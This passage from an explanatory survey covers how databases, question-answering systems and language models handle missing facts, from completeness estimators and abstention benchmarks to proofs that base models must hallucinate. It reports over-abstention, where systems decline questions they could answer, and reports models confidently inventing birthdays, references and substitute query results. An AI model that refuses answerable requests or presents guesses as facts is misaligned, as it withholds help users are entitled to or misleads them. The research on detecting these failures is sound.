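| Children | 71% | 1% | 78% |
| Marriage | 55% | 7% | 46% |

The later survey by Razniewski and colleagues gives 90–100% for every relation except marriage, but in the original results, six relations score at least 96%, three score between 78% and 89%, and marriage scores 46%.

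Some of the perfect scores were also easy to get. Everybody has exactly one place of birth, so the team labelled an entry complete whenever it contained one, which is the same test used under the partial completeness assumption. The result for place of death is more impressive, because a blank may mean either that the person is alive or that an editor left the place out. AMIE learned to tell the difference by using the class of living people.

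No comparable signal exists for marriage. Somebody who never married and somebody whose marriage no editor recorded both have an empty list, and their other facts may look much alike. When the learned rules classified a person's list of marriages as complete, they were right only 29% of the time. Treating every list as complete was right 38% of the time. Galárraga and colleagues say that guessing whether somebody is married is close to impossible even for a human. A system that relied on these rules would often answer "no" about marriages that had taken place.

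For some relations, an empty list cannot mean "no". Everybody has a date of birth, so a missing one is always a gap. Razniewski and colleagues describe a way to find such obligatory relations from the incomplete data itself. For example, the share of women with a recorded spouse differs between royal consorts and women in general, which suggests that marriage is not obligatory. If the share had been the same in every subclass, the method would have classified marriage as obligatory. In tests on YAGO and Wikidata, about 80% of the method's classifications were correct, but it found only 40% of the obligatory relations. It also relies on the recorded facts being a random sample of the true ones, and editors rarely choose facts at random.

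### Estimating how many entries are missing

A database can also be missing whole entries, such as the volcanoes that Wikidata does not list. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have seen. They have probably found most of the species if they keep seeing the same ones, but many more remain if nearly every sighting is of a new one.

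*Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (Luggen, Difallah and colleagues, 2019) applies this reasoning to Wikidata's edit history. An entity is observed once in each month in which at least one edit mentions it. The aim is to estimate *N*, the true size of a class. Let *n* be the number of observations for the class, *D* the number of different entities observed and *f*<sub>1</sub> the number observed exactly once.

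The first step is to estimate the chance that another observation would be of a new entity. If any one of the *n* observations had come last, it would have been new only when its entity appears nowhere else in the data. This is true of *f*<sub>1</sub> of the *n* observations, so the chance of seeing a new entity is about *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

The same result follows from probabilities. If each observation is an independent draw and entity *i* has probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, its chance of appearing exactly once in *n* draws is *n* *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Adding this up over all entities and dividing by *n* gives the expected value of *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*:

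Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

Each term is the chance that entity *i* is absent from the first *n* − 1 draws and then turns up in the next. The sum is exactly the chance that the *n*th draw gives a new entity, which for large *n* is almost the same as the chance that the following draw does. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues later used it to analyse hallucination in language models.

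The chance that the next observation is of a familiar entity is therefore about 1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. If all *N* entities are equally likely to appear, that chance is also *D*/*N*. Setting the two equal and solving for *N* gives

*N* = *D* / (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*).

Suppose 200 observations cover 120 different volcanoes, 50 of which appear only once. Then *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* is 0.25, and the estimate is 120/0.75 = 160, so about 40 volcanoes are missing. If every volcano had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be 120. If each had appeared only once, the denominator would be zero and the data would set no upper limit on the total.

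Luggen and colleagues tested several estimators on eight classes whose true size they could get from another source. The table compares the Good-Turing estimate with a count of the entities observed so far. The errors are averages over Wikidata's history, with recent months weighted more heavily.

| Class | True number | Number observed | Error of the plain count | Error of Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
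| Video game consoles | 184 | 144 | 64.7 | 57.7 |
| Volcanoes | 1,500 | 1,273 | 550.2 | 468.3 |
| Skyscrapers | 4,669 | 4,222 | 1,109.1 | 678.6 |
| Hospitals | 12,090 | 10,215 | 3,945 | 2,462 |
| Mountains | 1,000,809 | 444,222 | 751,938 | 671,874 |
| Czech municipalities | 6,258 | 6,256 | 26.6 | 22.2 |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 93 | 63 | 43.1 | 37.2 |
| Paintings by Van Gogh | 864 | 848 | 204.9 | 184.8 |

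Good-Turing had a smaller error for all eight classes, though often not by much. Razniewski and colleagues count five classes for which the estimators converged on the true number. They also caution that such experiments are hard to judge, because so few classes have a known size.

Part of the difficulty is that the method assumes the class has a fixed size, the observations are independent random draws, and each entity's chance of appearing does not change. The formula for *N* also requires all entities to be equally likely to appear, but famous volcanoes attract more edits than obscure ones. The volcanoes already observed then have a disproportionate share of the total probability, so the estimate of *N* tends to be too low. A volcano that no editor has heard of has almost no chance of appearing.

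Bulk imports cause the opposite error. When somebody adds hundreds of paintings at once, *f*<sub>1</sub> and the estimate both jump. For incomplete classes, Luggen and colleagues therefore recommend two other estimators. One limits how far *f*<sub>1</sub> can rise. The other, the jackknife, adds roughly *f*<sub>1</sub> to the number already observed, which would give about 170 volcanoes in the example.

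They also found these estimates useful when nobody knows the true size of a class. If the estimate has stayed very close to the count for about four months, the class is probably complete. French communes passed this test, but waterfalls did not. A system could reasonably answer "no" when a village is missing from the list of communes, but "unknown" when a waterfall is missing from its list. The estimate of 160 volcanoes would not justify either answer about a particular mountain, because it gives only the number of missing entries, not their names.

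### Language models reading incomplete records

These distinctions still matter when a language model reads the records. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave six models short sets of facts and rules, with an explicit instruction about how to treat missing facts. In one example, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The facts show that Service F passed its tests but do not mention approval. When asked whether Service F may go live, a model should answer "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under a partial closed-world assumption, the correct answer depends on whether the prompt lists permission to go live as a complete relation.

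The test has 320 such cases, each with three versions that differ only in the assumption. In 192 of them the correct answer changes with the assumption, and Belardinelli and colleagues counted a model as right only if it answered all three versions correctly. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 99% of these cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 77% and Llama 4 Scout in 18%. DeepSeek's model answered 94% of all the individual questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy score would have hidden much of the problem. None of the six models tested was a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

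The models had the most difficulty with the partial closed-world assumption. When a relation was not on the list of complete relations, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 always correctly answered "unknown". When it was on the list, they gave the correct answer, "false", only 62% and 57% of the time, and often answered "unknown" instead. This is over-abstention, since the prompt contained everything they needed. In a version where the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, both asked for more information on over a fifth of the requests they should have denied.

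The opposite mistake appeared when the facts came from two sources and only one was complete for the listed relations. About 30% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model, treated a fact's absence from an incomplete source as proof that the fact was false. The prompts in all these tests specified which relations were complete, which Wikidata seldom does.

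## How well do learned question-answering systems detect a missing answer?

PRECISE declined any question containing a word it could not match to the database. A system trained on examples has no such rule. If every question in its training data has an answer, it learns to answer every question. To make it abstain, developers usually add unanswerable questions to the training data, set a threshold on the system's confidence, or both.

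### Documents that lack the answer

NIST, the US standards agency, ran an early test of whether systems could detect a missing answer in TREC, its series of search system evaluations. Questions were no longer guaranteed to have an answer in the document collection, and a system could reply NIL if it found none (Voorhees, 2001, *Overview of the TREC 2001 Question Answering Track*). After the organisers removed eight faulty questions, NIL was correct for 49 of the remaining 492, so a system that always replied NIL would have been right 10% of the time. A question counted as unanswerable if the human assessor found no answer and no competing system returned a correct one, though this could not prove that the answer was missing.

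It is easier to be sure that an answer is missing when the source is a single paragraph. The first version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) paired each question with a paragraph that contained the answer, so a model could do well by picking whichever phrase looked most relevant. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Paid crowdworkers wrote these questions to refer to things in the paragraph and to have a plausible wrong answer there. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty, without naming it, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and the plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

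Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three models that estimated the chance that a question had no answer and abstained when that chance was high enough. They scored the models by F1, which here gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. The best model design scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5 and abstaining every time would have scored 48.9.

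The crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in a way that made the test much harder. The same model design scored at least 83.0 when a program made these questions by pairing questions with the wrong paragraph, or by swapping in different names, numbers or words with the opposite meaning. These scores are from 2018, and today's models are much stronger, but a test built from such automatic questions can still make abstention look easier than it is.

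### Low confidence and missing answers

A model can also fail when the paragraph does contain the answer. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* by training BERT, an early neural language model, on the original SQuAD. It answered 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18–48% of the questions in five other datasets, which used different kinds of text and question. Its confidence fell too little to reflect this drop in accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. A system that uses a single confidence threshold will therefore give too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

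Their remedy was a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It mainly uses the length of the passage and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one other dataset, then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a dataset it had not seen. If 80% of its answers had to be right, the system could answer 56.1% of the questions, compared with 48.2% when it relied on BERT's own confidence. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have answered 74.9%.

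The calibrator was almost no help in detecting missing answers. On SQuAD 2.0 it scored 54.0, compared with 48.9 for a baseline that treated every question alike. Kamath and colleagues note that the unanswerable questions look very similar to answerable ones, and that a model trained only on answerable questions gets all the unanswerable ones wrong. Training BERT on SQuAD 2.0 also didn't make it noticeably easier to predict errors on unfamiliar questions. Detecting that an answer is missing and detecting that the system's own answer is probably wrong are therefore separate problems.

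### Deleting parts of a knowledge base

A person can read a paragraph to check whether an answer is missing, but can't read through a large knowledge base. *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (Patidar, Faldu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by taking questions with known answers and deleting parts of the knowledge base. Its dataset, GrailQAbility, adapts an existing set of questions about Freebase, a large general knowledge base.

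They deleted entity types first, then relations, entities and facts. The order matters because deleting a type also removes its relations, and deleting an entity removes the facts about it. Each step made roughly 8% of the questions unanswerable. They deleted obscure items more often than well-known ones because real knowledge bases are more likely to lack obscure items. A question with several answers stayed answerable until all of its answers had been removed. By the end, 16,367 of the 50,507 questions, about a third, had no answer.

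Each of these questions has one of two labels. "No query possible" means nobody can write a correct logical form with what is left. "Query valid, no answer" means the correct logical form still runs but returns nothing. Suppose the college kept its records as a knowledge base containing the fact "Botany, taught by, Lindqvist", and somebody asked "Who teaches Botany?"

| Deleted item | Effect on the question | Correct label |
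|---|---|---|
| The type "teacher" | The relation "taught by" disappears too | No query possible |
| The relation "taught by" | The query has no relation to use | No query possible |
| The entity Botany | The query cannot name the course | No query possible |
| The entity Lindqvist | The query runs but finds nobody | Query valid, no answer |
| The fact itself | The query runs but finds nobody | Query valid, no answer |

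The deleted facts were true, so an empty result from a correct query always means "unknown" here, not "no". Every unanswerable question the method produces would become answerable if the deleted items were restored, so none of them tests whether a system can detect a false presumption, as CO-OP did.

### Right answers from wrong queries

Patidar and colleagues tested three systems, of which TIARA did best overall. TIARA retrieves schema elements and chains of facts that look relevant to a question, and the language model T5 then writes the logical form. They trained TIARA with and without unanswerable questions, and also tried a threshold below which it reported that no query was possible.

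In the table, a logical form counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one, or if TIARA correctly reports that none is possible. The answer score compares the final answer with the correct one, which is "no answer" for an unanswerable question.

| Training questions | Threshold | Logical form, answerable | Logical form, unanswerable | Answer, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable only | No | 79.2 | 9.0 | 59.0 |
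| Answerable only | Yes | 74.1 | 41.8 | 70.8 |
| Both kinds | No | 78.3 | 52.3 | 86.8 |
| Both kinds | Yes | 74.0 | 69.8 | 91.3 |

Training TIARA on unanswerable questions raised its logical-form score on such questions from 9.0 to 52.3 and lowered its score on answerable ones by less than one point. Adding the threshold raised the score on unanswerable questions to 69.8 but lowered the score on answerable ones by another 4.3 points. That further loss is over-abstention, because TIARA predicted that no query was possible when one was.

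The version with both changes also did better on gaps like those in its training data. It scored 78.7 when the missing item had already made a training question unanswerable, and 62.0 when the gap was new. In real use, unanswerable questions will often involve new gaps, so the lower score is probably the better guide.

Without the threshold, TIARA trained on both kinds of question had an answer score of 86.8 but a logical-form score of only 52.3, because it often reached the correct answer through an incorrect logical form. For example, if somebody deletes the college's "taught by" relation and a user asks who teaches Drama, the system might use a similar relation, "examined by", and find no examiner recorded for Drama. It then returns "no answer", which counts as correct even though the query used the wrong relation. If a clerk later entered the examiner's name, the same query would return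 the examiner as the teacher.

In GrailQAbility, deleting one relation made it impossible to find the leagues in the same football league system as the Highland Football League. One question-answering system searched instead for leagues that played the same sport and returned 152 answers, although the original question had only seven.

The gap between the two scores was widest when a relation was missing, with an answer score of 83.6 and a logical-form score of 40.5. The threshold raised the logical-form score to 77.1 because TIARA rejected many of the substitute queries. But for missing facts, the threshold lowered the logical-form score from 63.7 to 53.4, while the answer score rose slightly from 90.9 to 92.6. TIARA was rejecting correct queries that would have returned nothing, but "no answer" still counted as the right answer.

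The two kinds of gap need different remedies, so an evaluation that checks only whether a system abstained does not measure whether it would give the asker the right advice.

### Ranking queries instead of writing them

Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam (2024) designed RetinaQA to separate the two kinds of gap. The system lists complete candidate logical forms, and a separate model scores how well each fits the question, instead of the system writing one logical form and evaluating its own output.

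RetinaQA gets its candidate queries from two sources. It first finds the entities named in the question and follows recorded facts for up to two steps from each. This fails when a necessary fact is missing, so RetinaQA also generates a sketch, a logical form with blanks in place of the entities, types and relations, and fills the blanks from the schema and the entities it found. Because this second method doesn't use the recorded facts, it can produce the correct query for "Who teaches Botany?" even when the teacher isn't recorded.

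If the best candidate query scores below a threshold, RetinaQA reports that no query is possible. Otherwise it runs the query, and an empty result means the query is valid but the records contain no answer.

When trained on both answerable and unanswerable questions, RetinaQA gave the correct logical form or label for 82.1% of unanswerable questions and 75.2% of answerable ones. When Faldu and colleagues ran TIARA themselves, it scored 66.7% and 67.0%, lower than in the earlier tests. RetinaQA still scored 71.2% and 75.0% when trained only on answerable questions, which is useful because developers may not have unanswerable ones to train on.

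Much of the score on unanswerable questions depended on the sketches. It fell to 20.7% without the parts that wrote and filled them. Pangu, another system that ranks candidates, finds them only by following recorded facts. It scored 78.4% when a relation was missing and about 1% when a fact was missing, because it nearly always reported that no query was possible. Its answer score for missing facts was still 69.7.

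When RetinaQA failed on a question with missing data, its list of candidate queries usually didn't include the correct one. Most often, it had failed to match a name in the question to the right entity, similar to the misreading of "Who gives Botany?"

### Working from a hundred examples

RetinaQA learned from thousands of questions about the same knowledge base it was tested on. *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tested a harder and more realistic case. Systems could learn from 2,858 answerable questions in another dataset, but had only 100 examples from the target dataset, half of them unanswerable. RetinaQA's logical-form score fell to 26.0 on 250 answerable questions from GrailQAbility and was 58.4 on 250 unanswerable ones.

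FUn-FuSIC uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a query and then checks it. It rejects a query that contains a syntax error or contradicts the schema. If the query returns nothing, the system only gives a warning, because the empty result may come from a mistake or reflect a real gap in the data. GPT-4 also translates the query back into English and compares it with the original question, and a mismatch again produces only a warning. TQA, too, translated its queries back into English, but it left the comparison to the user.

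After a failed check, GPT-4 gets a description of the problem and tries again, up to four times. If no query passes every check, the program considers the queries that passed at least one of the fallible checks. It accepts a non-empty answer if enough of these queries return it. Otherwise, it accepts a query with an empty result, and if there is none, it reports that no query is possible.

FUn-FuSIC scored 61.2 on answerable questions and 59.2 on unanswerable ones. A version without the checks and repairs scored 59.2 and 37.2, so the extra steps mainly helped with unanswerable questions. In a smaller test on 100 questions from a second dataset, removing the comparison with the original question cut the score on unanswerable questions from 62 to 10. On GrailQAbility, FUn-FuSIC still did poorly when only data was missing, scoring 36.5, compared with 70.9 when the schema had a gap. These scores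 come from single runs and use a looser test of whether two queries match, so they are not directly comparable with scores from RetinaQA's original tests.

### Questions that no SQL query can answer

Databases made of tables raise the same problem. In *TrustSQL*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) call a question infeasible if no SQL query on the database can answer it. They wrote infeasible questions of five types. The examples below are for a database about orchestras.

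| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing column that resembles a real one | What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows? |
| Missing column that would fit the database | Which orchestra has the most members? |
| Missing column on an unrelated subject | What aircraft does Charles Dutoit own? |
| Task beyond SQL | Identify the top three significant features that influence attendance. |
| Need for outside knowledge | What advantages does diversity bring to an orchestra? |

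The first type can lead to a convincing mistake. The orchestra database records attendance but not capacity, and one system answered the question about capacity by averaging attendance. It returned 1326.4 without warning the user that this was average attendance.

TrustSQL has four sets of test questions, about flights, university courses, health records and a mixture of subjects. Half the questions in each set are infeasible. A system scores 1 for a correct query or for declining an infeasible question, scores 0 for declining a feasible one, and loses *c* points for a wrong query or any attempt at an infeasible question. Lee and colleagues average these scores and express them as percentages, so a system that declines every question scores 50 whatever the value of *c*.

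One system used GPT-4o to reject infeasible questions before the older GPT-3.5 wrote any SQL. With no penalty, it scored 88.9 on the flight questions and gave correct queries for 79.0% of the feasible half. Because the score averages the two halves, the system must have declined almost 99% of the infeasible questions (2 × 88.9 − 79.0 = 98.8). The same calculation gives 97% for university courses, 89% for health records and 96% for the mixed set.

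However, this system scored below zero on all four sets when the penalty was 10. Most of the lost points came from wrong queries for feasible questions. Here too, recognizing an unanswerable question and noticing a wrong answer were separate problems, and this system was worse at the second.

Lee and colleagues then had GPT-4o check each query that GPT-3.5 wrote. At a penalty of 10, this raised the score on the flight questions to 51.4, the best result in that setting and 1.4 points above declining every question. But the system gave correct queries for only 9.0% of the feasible flight questions, compared with 81.5% when GPT-3.5 answered everything, so for most users it would have been nearly as useless as a system that declined everything.

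A cheaper method used GPT-3.5 to generate five queries and answered only if all five agreed. It gave correct queries for 34.5% of the feasible flight questions but made more mistakes, and scored 41.0. At a penalty of 10, only two results across all the systems and question sets were above 50. One of them, 50.1, came from a system that gave one correct query for the mixed set and declined all the remaining questions.

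Lee and colleagues treat any score above zero as good enough for use, reasoning that the benefits then exceed the harm. This standard is generous, since declining every question scores 50. That 50 depends on the share of infeasible questions, which is probably too high. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial product in which about 20% of users' questions were problematic. If 20% of the questions were infeasible, declining every question would score only 20.

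### Abstaining while choosing tables and columns

A system can also stop before it writes a query. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the step in which a language model lists the tables and columns the query will need. The model's probabilities were not useful for detecting mistakes, because they were close to 1 whether the choice was right or wrong.

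They looked instead at the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer. They had the model list tables for questions with known answers and marked the token (a word or piece of a word) where a list first went wrong, called a branching point. They then replaced that token with the right one and let the model continue, marking any further branching points. More than 90% of the faulty lists had only one or two. They used these examples to train a small classifier for each layer to recognise a branching point as it happened.

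Chen and colleagues set the classifiers' cut-offs with conformal prediction, a statistical method. For each held-out token already labelled "branching" or "not branching", they subtract the probability a classifier gives the true label from 1. They choose ε so that about 90% of the results are no larger than ε. For a new token, they keep every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the new token comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the kept labels include the true one at least 90% of the time.

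Five of the classifiers then vote, and the vote can reject the true label only if at least half of them reject it. Each classifier rejects the true label at most 10% of the time, so on average at most 10% of the five reject it. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least half reject it is at most 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The vote therefore keeps the true label for at least 80% of tokens, even if the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues use a slightly stricter form of voting with the same guarantee.

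The results were better than that minimum on BIRD, a large collection of questions about realistic databases. Without abstention, the model chose exactly the right tables for 79.7% of questions. With abstention, it chose tables for 68.1% of questions and was right for 98.9% of those. It declined the other 31.9%, made up of 19.1% that it would have got wrong and 12.8% that it would have got right.

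Instead of declining, the system can ask the user at each suspected branching point whether a table or column is relevant. With this help, a fairly small model wrote correct queries for 64.7% of the BIRD questions, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method using that model. When given a perfect choice of tables and columns, the model reached 66.2%. Even then, about a third of the queries were wrong, and the guarantee does not cover those errors.

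BIRD also assumes that every question has a correct query. The experiments show that the system can detect its own mistakes in choosing tables, but not that it would notice when the right column does not exist.

### Missing values and ambiguous columns

Saxer and colleagues examined which gaps a language model can detect from its instructions alone. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 with a cancer research database of 25 tables. The prompt contained the schema, rules for when to reply "unanswerable question", and in some versions a few worked examples. They tested the model on 80 questions that it should have declined, ten in each of eight categories.

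The model declined a little over a third of these questions when given only the rules, and about 80% when also given five examples each of answerable and unanswerable questions. It recognised nearly all the questions that needed a missing column, outside knowledge or something other than a query. But it declined only half of those that asked about a missing value, and three of the ten for which several columns could fit. For example, a model asked for "the score" of a gene in lung cancer can pick one of several score columns instead of declining.

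The pattern arose because the prompt listed every column but not the values stored in them. For a question about genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues", the prompt showed that there was a column for tissues, but not that none of the tissues was Martian. GrailQAbility's scoring would count a valid query with an empty result as correct for such a question. Saxer and colleagues counted only the reply "unanswerable question" as correct, so their score for missing values may understate how well the whole system would handle such questions.

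The overall figure of 80% may also be too high because the prompt often contained examples very similar to the test question. Its unanswerable examples came from the same 80 questions, leaving out only the one being asked. Each category has ten questions, so a single question changes its score by ten percentage points.

### Results from 2026

In newer tests, systems still answer when they should abstain. *KG-Guard* (2026) reports on a language model that was given part of a knowledge base retrieved by a program. When that part contained none of the correct answers, the model abstained only 35–57% of the time, depending on the dataset.

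*ABISS* (2026) tested ten models on nearly 6,000 ambiguous or unanswerable questions about SQL databases. Language models had written the questions, and a series of checks had filtered them. The models lost the most points by answering without first asking the user what the question meant. They often failed to notice that a question was ambiguous, but when they did, they could usually identify the type of ambiguity.

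## Why do language models answer when they lack the fact?

A language model has no schema to match a question against and no records to search, so it never gets an empty result. Its probabilities for the next word always add up to 1, so it can always produce a next word, whether or not training supplied the fact. The model writes "I don't know" only if that continuation, like any other, is likely enough.

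In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Most language models give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so they will occasionally produce a false one. One false answer in a billion would hardly matter, so Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, set out to calculate how often false answers have to occur.

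### Predicting text and stating facts

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word. The result is called a base model. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a program that used the same probabilities to write whole sentences about who ate what, where and when would nearly always write something false, because most such combinations never happened.

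A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know", or by reciting documents from an error-free training set. A model that did either would predict new text poorly, and pretraining optimizes for prediction. The statistical argument therefore depends on showing that a model that predicts well must also make errors.

### Using a language model as a classifier

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with judging whether a statement is valid. They assume that the training text contains no errors, and they call the set of plausible but false texts *E*. In an imaginary test, half the items are valid texts, sampled in proportion to how often they appear in real writing, and the other half are picked at random from *E*. A language model can take this test if we count it as judging a text valid when it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of texts in *E*.

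Let err<sub>iiv</sub> be the share of test items the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the chance that a text it writes is false. Then

err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the cut-off of 1/|*E*| and the share of real text above it.

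The proof treats false texts that the model accepts separately from valid texts that it rejects. Each false text makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The model accepts a false text only if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, so each accepted false text adds more than twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.

The valid texts that the model rejects are all at or below the cut-off. Suppose they make up a share *b* of real text, and so *b*/2 of the test. The model must give everything at or below the cut-off a total probability of at least *b* − *δ*. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has probability at most 1/|*E*|. The rest belongs to false texts. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

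### When a fifth of birthdays appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a training set consists of *N* statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are singleton facts, which occur exactly once. This singleton rate is a share of statements, not people. If ten statements give Einstein's birthday five times, Curie's three times and two other people's once each, the rate is 2/10, although two of the four people appear only once.

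There is also about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement will be about somebody missing from the training set, according to the Good-Turing estimate, which Luggen and colleagues used to look for gaps in Wikidata.

For such people, the model can only judge dates by chance. Kalai and colleagues prove this by imagining that chance picks each missing person's birthday after training has finished, which changes nothing because the model never saw the date. Suppose the model accepts a share *q* of the 365 possible dates for one such person. It then accepts the true date with probability *q*, and a random wrong date with the same probability. Its average error rate on a test that is half true and half false is

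½(1 − *q*) + ½*q* = ½.

The missing birthdays therefore contribute about 0.2 × ½ = 0.1 to err<sub>iiv</sub>, and doubling this gives an error rate of 20%.

Two corrections lower the bound even if *δ* is zero. The first is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, because each question has two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. The second is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, which allows for chance variation in a training set of *N* statements. With 100 million statements, this second correction is about 1.5 points and the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. With only a million, it is nearly 12 points and the guarantee is much weaker.

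The error rate need not be much higher than 20%. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else. If it hasn't seen 20% of the birthdays, it gets 364/365 of those wrong, so its overall error rate is just under 20%.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. People write "I don't know" when they themselves lack a fact, so the model learns little from these examples about which facts it lacks. A larger collection of text may not help either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of things that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

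### Capitals and book titles

Nearly every country's capital appears many times in training text. The singleton rate for capitals is therefore close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate that the bound implies. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

Invented books and articles are harder to explain. Authors list their real publications on web pages and CVs, and other writers cite them, so Kalai and Vempala expected few singletons among them and saw no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum, so a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. They also suggest that the model may be poorly suited to storing titles, even when the training text repeats them.

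### How a model can escape the bound

The bound forces errors only when *δ* is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If 70% of real text lies above the cut-off but only 60% of the model's output does, raising the probabilities of all texts above the cut-off would improve the model's predictions. Training adjusts the model to improve its predictions, so it should remove most of this difference.

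The table compares two models that have memorized the same 80% of birthdays. For the other 20%, one guesses a date at random and the other replies "I don't know". The first model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, while the second gives "I don't know" a probability of 1.

| | Guesses missing birthdays | Abstains on missing birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output above the cut-off | 80% | 100% |
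| Real text above the cut-off | 80% | 80% |
| *δ* | 0 | 20 points |
| Wrong answers | about 20% | 0 |

The model that abstains makes no errors, but it predicts real text less well, because people do state those birthdays when they write. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered everything else with "I don't know".

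The model that abstains is miscalibrated only as a predictor of text. Its confidence can still be perfectly calibrated. It may correctly estimate that its best guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and abstain for that reason. A system can therefore follow Chow's rule without being subject to the bound.

Training after pretraining could in principle teach a model to abstain instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails because most tests reward guessing.

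### Experiments with singleton facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared in training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model can easily combine the cast of one film with the director of another. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so the result is consistent with the bound.

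Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. A lower singleton rate again led to fewer hallucinations. The theory also implies that deliberate miscalibration might help, so in some runs they repeated a few examples many times. With a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucinations in the smallest T5 model by roughly 40%. The same treatment increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, but repeating examples early in training reduced it by 8–10%.

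When the models could choose what to write about, the repetition made them more likely to write facts they had learned well. It did little to improve their answers to direct questions. In the smallest T5 model, errors in completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same after the repetition, but kept falling slowly without it. A user who asks for an obscure person's birthday would probably still get an invented date.

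Evidence from larger models also suggests that frequency matters, though much of it is anecdotal. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models are rarely wrong about Einstein's birthday or dissertation title. When they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three got the title and year wrong.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning trains a base model further on a smaller set of examples, usually questions or instructions paired with good answers. This teaches the model to respond helpfully, but some of the answers may contain facts it never learned. Training it to reproduce those answers could teach it to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts.

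In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. They turned Wikidata facts into questions and asked the base model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. They recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each set, then used these answers to sort the facts into four groups.

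| Group | Share of facts | Example | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? | Most likely answer always right |
| Maybe known | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Most likely answer sometimes right |
| Weakly known | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Right only in some random samples |
| Unknown | 36% | Where is Benedict located? | Never right |

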